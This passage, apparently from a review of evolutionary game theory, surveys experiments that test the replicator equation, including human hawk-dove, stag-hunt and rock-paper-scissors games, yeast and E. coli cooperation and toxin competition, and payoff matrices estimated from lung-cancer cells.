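| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the sixth |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The difference increased from κ = 0.4 to 0.6 and again from 0.6 to 0.8. Each comparison gave a p-value of 0.031, the smallest possible for this test with six sessions, so the difference must have changed in the predicted direction in every session.

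At κ = 0.6, half of the sessions stayed near the mixed state, although it is unstable in theory. One reason may be that the sessions were too short. Populations leave the mixed state at a rate of 0.4 when κ = 0.6, compared with 1.2 when κ = 0.8 and 2 when κ = 1, where the two roles are fully separate.

The equation predicts the details less accurately. In the mixed states, people played Hawk less often than predicted. At κ = 1, the Hawk populations were at least 96% Hawks, but the Dove populations also contained up to almost 20% Hawks. Benndorf and colleagues think some of these Hawks temporarily accepted lower payoffs, hoping to push their group towards the better equilibrium. At κ = 0.8, the two populations switched places as the more hawkish one several times in some sessions.

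The separation at κ = 1 was sharper than the 60 points that Oprea and colleagues found. The German students had almost twice as long, and their screens showed separate payoff tables for their own group and the other one. With κ = 1 the table for their own group contained only zeros, which made it easier to see that only the other group affected their payoffs.

The switch at κ = 1/2 also occurs in dynamics other than the replicator equation. If, near the mixed state, each population moves towards its better action at a speed proportional to that action's payoff advantage, the mixed state becomes unstable at the same κ, however fast each population reacts.

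### Stag hunts and starting shares

A stag hunt tests whether the starting share decides the outcome. In 2001 Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three versions in which the threshold was always 80% stag hunters but the incentive to choose the better action varied. These are the payoffs in the versions with the strongest and the weakest incentive:

| | Stag with stag | Stag with hare | Hare with stag | Hare with hare |
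|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest incentive | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Weakest incentive | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

If q is the share of stag hunters, stag's advantage is 50q − 40 in the first game and 15q − 12 in the second. The second expression is 0.3 times the first, so under the replicator equation the two games have the same basins and differ only in how fast q changes. People reacted more strongly when the incentive was larger, and their choices depended more on what had happened before. A weak incentive makes errors more likely, and errors can move a small group across the threshold between the basins.

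Players in early experiments with coordination games often settled on the safe choice, which suggested that risk dominance determined the outcome. Later results were mixed. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar stag hunts, and whenever a convention emerged, play converged to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. This replicated a result from Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000).

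Convergence to stag is consistent with the threshold, because a group that starts with enough stag hunters should converge to it. But people who have played similar games bring expectations that affect the starting share of stag hunters. That share is an input to the replicator equation, so the equation cannot predict which convention an experienced group will adopt.

### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

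Rock-paper-scissors is a sharper test because the replicator equation and best-response dynamics predict cycles of different sizes. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, compared a stable and an unstable version of the game. The payoffs in each version, minus the payoff for a draw, are as follows.

| | Gain against Rock, Paper, Scissors | Loss against Rock, Paper, Scissors |
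|---|---|---|
| Stable game | 60, 60, 30 | 12, 12, 6 |
| Unstable game | 12, 12, 6 | 60, 60, 30 |

Both games have the same mixed equilibrium, with one quarter Rock, one quarter Paper and one half Scissors. In the first game the product of the gains is larger than the product of the losses, so under the replicator equation the population spirals in towards the equilibrium. In the second game the product of the gains is smaller, so the population spirals away from it. The eigenvalues of the linearised equation at the equilibrium are −6 ± 15.6i in the first game and 6 ± 15.6i in the second, so each turn of the spiral reduces a small disturbance to 9% of its size in the first game and multiplies it by 11 in the second.

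Eleven groups of eight students played three-minute periods. Each person played against the average of the whole group and could choose any mixture of the three strategies by clicking on a triangle. The triangle's colours showed what every mixture would currently earn. In one condition, the person's strategy moved to the chosen point immediately. In another, it moved there slowly, taking ten seconds to go from one corner to the next. In two others, everyone chose simultaneously every nine seconds. Six groups played each combination of game and condition.

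With slow adjustment, populations typically cycled around the equilibrium about ten times in three minutes. The cycles also persisted in the stable game, where the replicator equation and best-response dynamics both predict convergence. They were smaller than in the unstable game and shrank over the five periods of a block, but even in later periods the population stayed about 0.1 from the equilibrium.

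That distance is less than 0.18, which is how far the population moves when one person in eight switches from one pure strategy to another. Individual errors could therefore keep the cycles going. Cason and colleagues also point out that large steps can sustain a cycle in a stable game, as happens in models with separate generations.

In the unstable game, the replicator equation predicts that the cycles grow until they approach the edge of the triangle. Best-response dynamics lead to a fixed triangular cycle, with an average squared distance of 0.187 from the equilibrium. The observed cycles were smaller than this triangular cycle in all conditions. They fit a modified rule, in which people move towards the best response but make errors, better than they fit the replicator equation.

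The average shares also depart from the equilibrium in the direction of the average over the triangular cycle:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| Average over the triangular cycle | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 51.1 |
| Observed, instant adjustment | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.8 |
| Observed, slow adjustment | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 49.1 |

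Reversing the order of the strategies in the unstable game also reversed the direction of the cycles, as every rule considered here predicts.

Simultaneous choice gave less regular results. To count cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and recorded how often the population crossed it in each direction. They found no significant rotation in the stable game with simultaneous choice. In *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*, Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) corrected two errors in the counting method and still found no significant rotation around the equilibrium. They did find it when they started the line at points they considered closer to people's average choices.

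The evidence for these extra cycles is weak. When people could choose only pure strategies, the population crossed the moved line 4.1 times per period in one direction and 3.3 times in the other. The new end point had 40% Paper, but the observed average was 32%. Searching over many such points also makes a significant result easier to find.

Another experiment that Cason and colleagues describe found no cycles. Moshe Hoffman, Sigrid Suetens, Martin Nowak and Uri Gneezy had 30 groups of eight people choose simultaneously for 100 rounds, with a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.1, 1 or 3. With gains of 1 and 3, the groups' distance from the equal split was about what random sampling would produce. It was larger with a gain of 0.1, where the equilibrium is unstable, as the theory predicts.

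All these groups were small, with one person making up 8% to 20% of a population in the hawk-dove experiments. Each result also rests on a handful of independent groups. The participants did not have to copy anyone. They could see or work out what each option would earn and switch to an action nobody was using, whereas an absent type never appears under the replicator equation. Their behaviour is evidence about how informed people adapt. The equation may describe people better when they know only what others do and how much it earns them.

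### Yeast that shares its sugar

Microbes inherit their type, as Taylor and Jonker assumed in their derivation, rather than deliberating or copying others. When cells divide, the log of the ratio of two types changes, by definition, at a rate equal to the difference in their growth rates. An experiment can still test whether the growth rates depend only on each type's share of the population, and whether that dependence is linear.

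Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by producing invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars outside the cell. The producer captures only about 1% of these sugars, and the rest diffuse away to other cells. Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden (2009) mixed producers, the cooperators, with a strain of cheaters that make no invertase and save the resources needed to produce it. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that most of the mixtures converged to a state with both strains present. Each strain grows faster than the other when it is rare, as in a coexistence game.

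Payoffs linear in the amount of sugar cannot explain this. Let x be the share of cooperators, and measure sugar so that each cooperator makes one unit. A cheater then gets 0.99x, and a cooperator gets 0.99x + 0.01. If growth were proportional to sugar, cooperators would have a constant advantage of 0.01 minus the growth they lose by making the enzyme, and the same strain would take over from any starting mix.

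*Games microbes play*, the abstract of a talk by Gore from 2010, explains the coexistence by nonlinear benefits. If each further unit of sugar adds less growth than the one before, the extra 1% is worth a lot when cooperators are rare and sugar is scarce, and very little when they are common. Suppose, for illustration, that growth equals the square root of the sugar and that the enzyme costs 0.02. The strains grow equally fast when

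√(0.99x + 0.01) − √(0.99x) = 0.02.

The two roots are 0.26 and 0.24, so x is about 5.8%. Below that share, cooperators grow faster, and above it, cheaters do, so the mixture is stable.

Unlike a fixed type, the normal yeast makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so it cooperates mainly when cheaters surround it. Spatial structure always helped the cooperators in Gore's experiments, although a theoretical model had predicted that it could harm them in games of this kind.

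### When density decides the outcome

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, repeated the competition with populations that could also die out. They started 60 cultures with different densities and different shares of cooperators. Every day for five days, they diluted each culture 667-fold and let it regrow, which gave about 50 generations.

A separatrix divided the starting states by both cell density and the share of cooperators. Cultures that started with a high enough density spiralled towards a state with 8.6% cooperators and about 58,000 cells per microlitre, while those below the separatrix went extinct. No equation for the shares alone can describe this, because two cultures with the same share of cooperators could differ in whether they survived.

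The spiral arises because population density and the share of cooperators affect each other. At low density there is little free sugar, and cooperators grow faster because they keep 1% of what they make. As their share rises, they produce more sugar and the population grows. Cheaters then do better, and the share of cooperators falls again. Below the separatrix the share of cooperators also rises, but the culture dies before they can produce enough sugar, so a rising share does not show that the culture will survive.

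Cheaters reduced the equilibrium density by only about 3%, but the mixed cultures were much less robust. Sanchez and Gore diluted some cultures much more heavily for one day and permanently raised the daily dilution of others from 667-fold to 1,739-fold.

| Disturbance | Surviving cultures of cooperators only | Surviving mixed cultures |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold dilution for one day | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
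| Sudden rise to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Rise to 1,739-fold in two steps | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The last two rows end with the same conditions but have different outcomes. A sudden change moves the separatrix past the mixed population, which is then in the basin of extinction. With an intermediate step, the population can settle at a new equilibrium before the separatrix moves again.

*Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) describes an experiment with another yeast that controlled population density to test how the frequency of physical contact between cells affects competition between cooperators and cheaters. Density also limited the coexistence of the two types in this yeast, although their interaction did not depend on a shared sugar.

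### Bacteria with a threshold

Some strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* produce colicins, toxins that kill closely related strains. Making colicins reduces the producers' own growth, so producers gain an advantage only if the toxin harms their competitors enough. In 1981, Lin Chao and Bruce Levin measured how common producers must be to displace a sensitive strain. *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution* reports that producers needed a starting share of about 10% in shaken liquid, but succeeded from a share as low as 0.1% on agar plates, where cells stay in place.

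A simple model reproduces the threshold in the liquid. Let x be the share of producers, c the cost of making the toxin, and mx the reduction that the toxin causes in the growth of sensitive cells. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(mx − c),

and producers take over from shares above c/m. A threshold of 10% would mean that the toxin harms sensitive cells ten times as much as it costs the producers when nearly all cells are producers. Other rules of adaptation would give the same threshold, so the experiment confirms the coordination game and not a particular equation.

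The agar result requires a different model. When cells meet at random, they are all exposed to the same concentration of toxin, but a cluster of producers on a plate creates a high concentration around itself and gets the resources left by the cells it kills. Producers can therefore benefit even when they are very rare in the population as a whole.

Spatial structure doesn't always help the producers. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* describes how separating the strains can protect sensitive cells, because the toxin then reaches only those near a boundary. Mixing the strains exposes more sensitive cells to the toxin. The effect of structure depends on whether it mainly concentrates the toxin or keeps it away from sensitive cells. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* reports that density and nutrients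 also help determine which strain survives, so a threshold measured in one flask may not hold in another.

### Payoff matrices from lung-cancer cells

In 2019, Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues estimated a payoff matrix directly from growing cells. As *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* describes, they grew lung-cancer cells sensitive to the drug alectinib together with lung-cancer cells resistant to it. They did this under four conditions, with or without the drug and with or without fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that often surround a tumour.

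If payoffs are linear, such an experiment can measure the whole payoff matrix. Researchers start cultures with different shares q of sensitive cells and plot each type's growth rate against q. The sensitive cells' rate should lie on a straight line from a₁₂ at q = 0 to a₁₁ at q = 1, and the resistant cells' rate on a line from a₂₂ to a₂₁. The ends of the two lines give the four entries. Where the lines cross, the types grow equally fast, so the population has a mixed rest point.

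Kaznatcheev and colleagues found that the two types played a coexistence game without the drug or the fibroblasts. The drug and the fibroblasts could change this to a game in which one type had the advantage whatever its share of the population. A treatment can therefore determine whether both types persist, as well as how fast they grow.

The good fit doesn't show that the replicator equation is the right model. Other researchers fitted the same data with the Gompertz model, in which growth slows as a population gets larger. In 2026, *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?* fitted them with a Lotka–Volterra model that includes the numbers of both types and lets the drug's effect depend on their ratio. In all three analyses, the researchers described their model as adequate. All three also found that alectinib slows the growth of sensitive cells and does not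 affect resistant cells grown alone, but the data are not enough to establish which law of growth is correct.

*Inverse game theory characterizes frequency-dependent selection driven by karyotypic diversity* (2026) uses game theory to infer from data how types of breast-cancer cells with different chromosomes interact. Shares alone are not enough to infer every payoff, because adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix doesn't change how the shares move. With two types, a₁₁ − a₂₁ and a₁₂ − a₂₂ can be inferred from the shares, but the four separate payoffs cannot. Measuring each type's growth rate, as Kaznatcheev and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

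Adaptive therapy adjusts treatment to keep sensitive cells alive, so that they hold back the resistant ones. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) tested this with alectinib in mice and found, contrary to its hypothesis, that it was not a beneficial alternative. As the title suggests, a game measured in cell culture may not hold in a living tumour, because the interactions can change with density and the cells can continue to evolve.

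*The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* goes further and calls the replicator equation unsuitable for any population that grows substantially, such as a metastatic tumour. This is too strict, because the derivation from growth allows the total number of cells to change as long as the differences in growth rate between types depend only on their shares. In a growing tumour, however, crowding and nutrient supply also change, and cells interact mainly with their neighbours. One would have to measure the payoffs at several densities, and in realistically structured tissue, before using them to predict which cells will take over.
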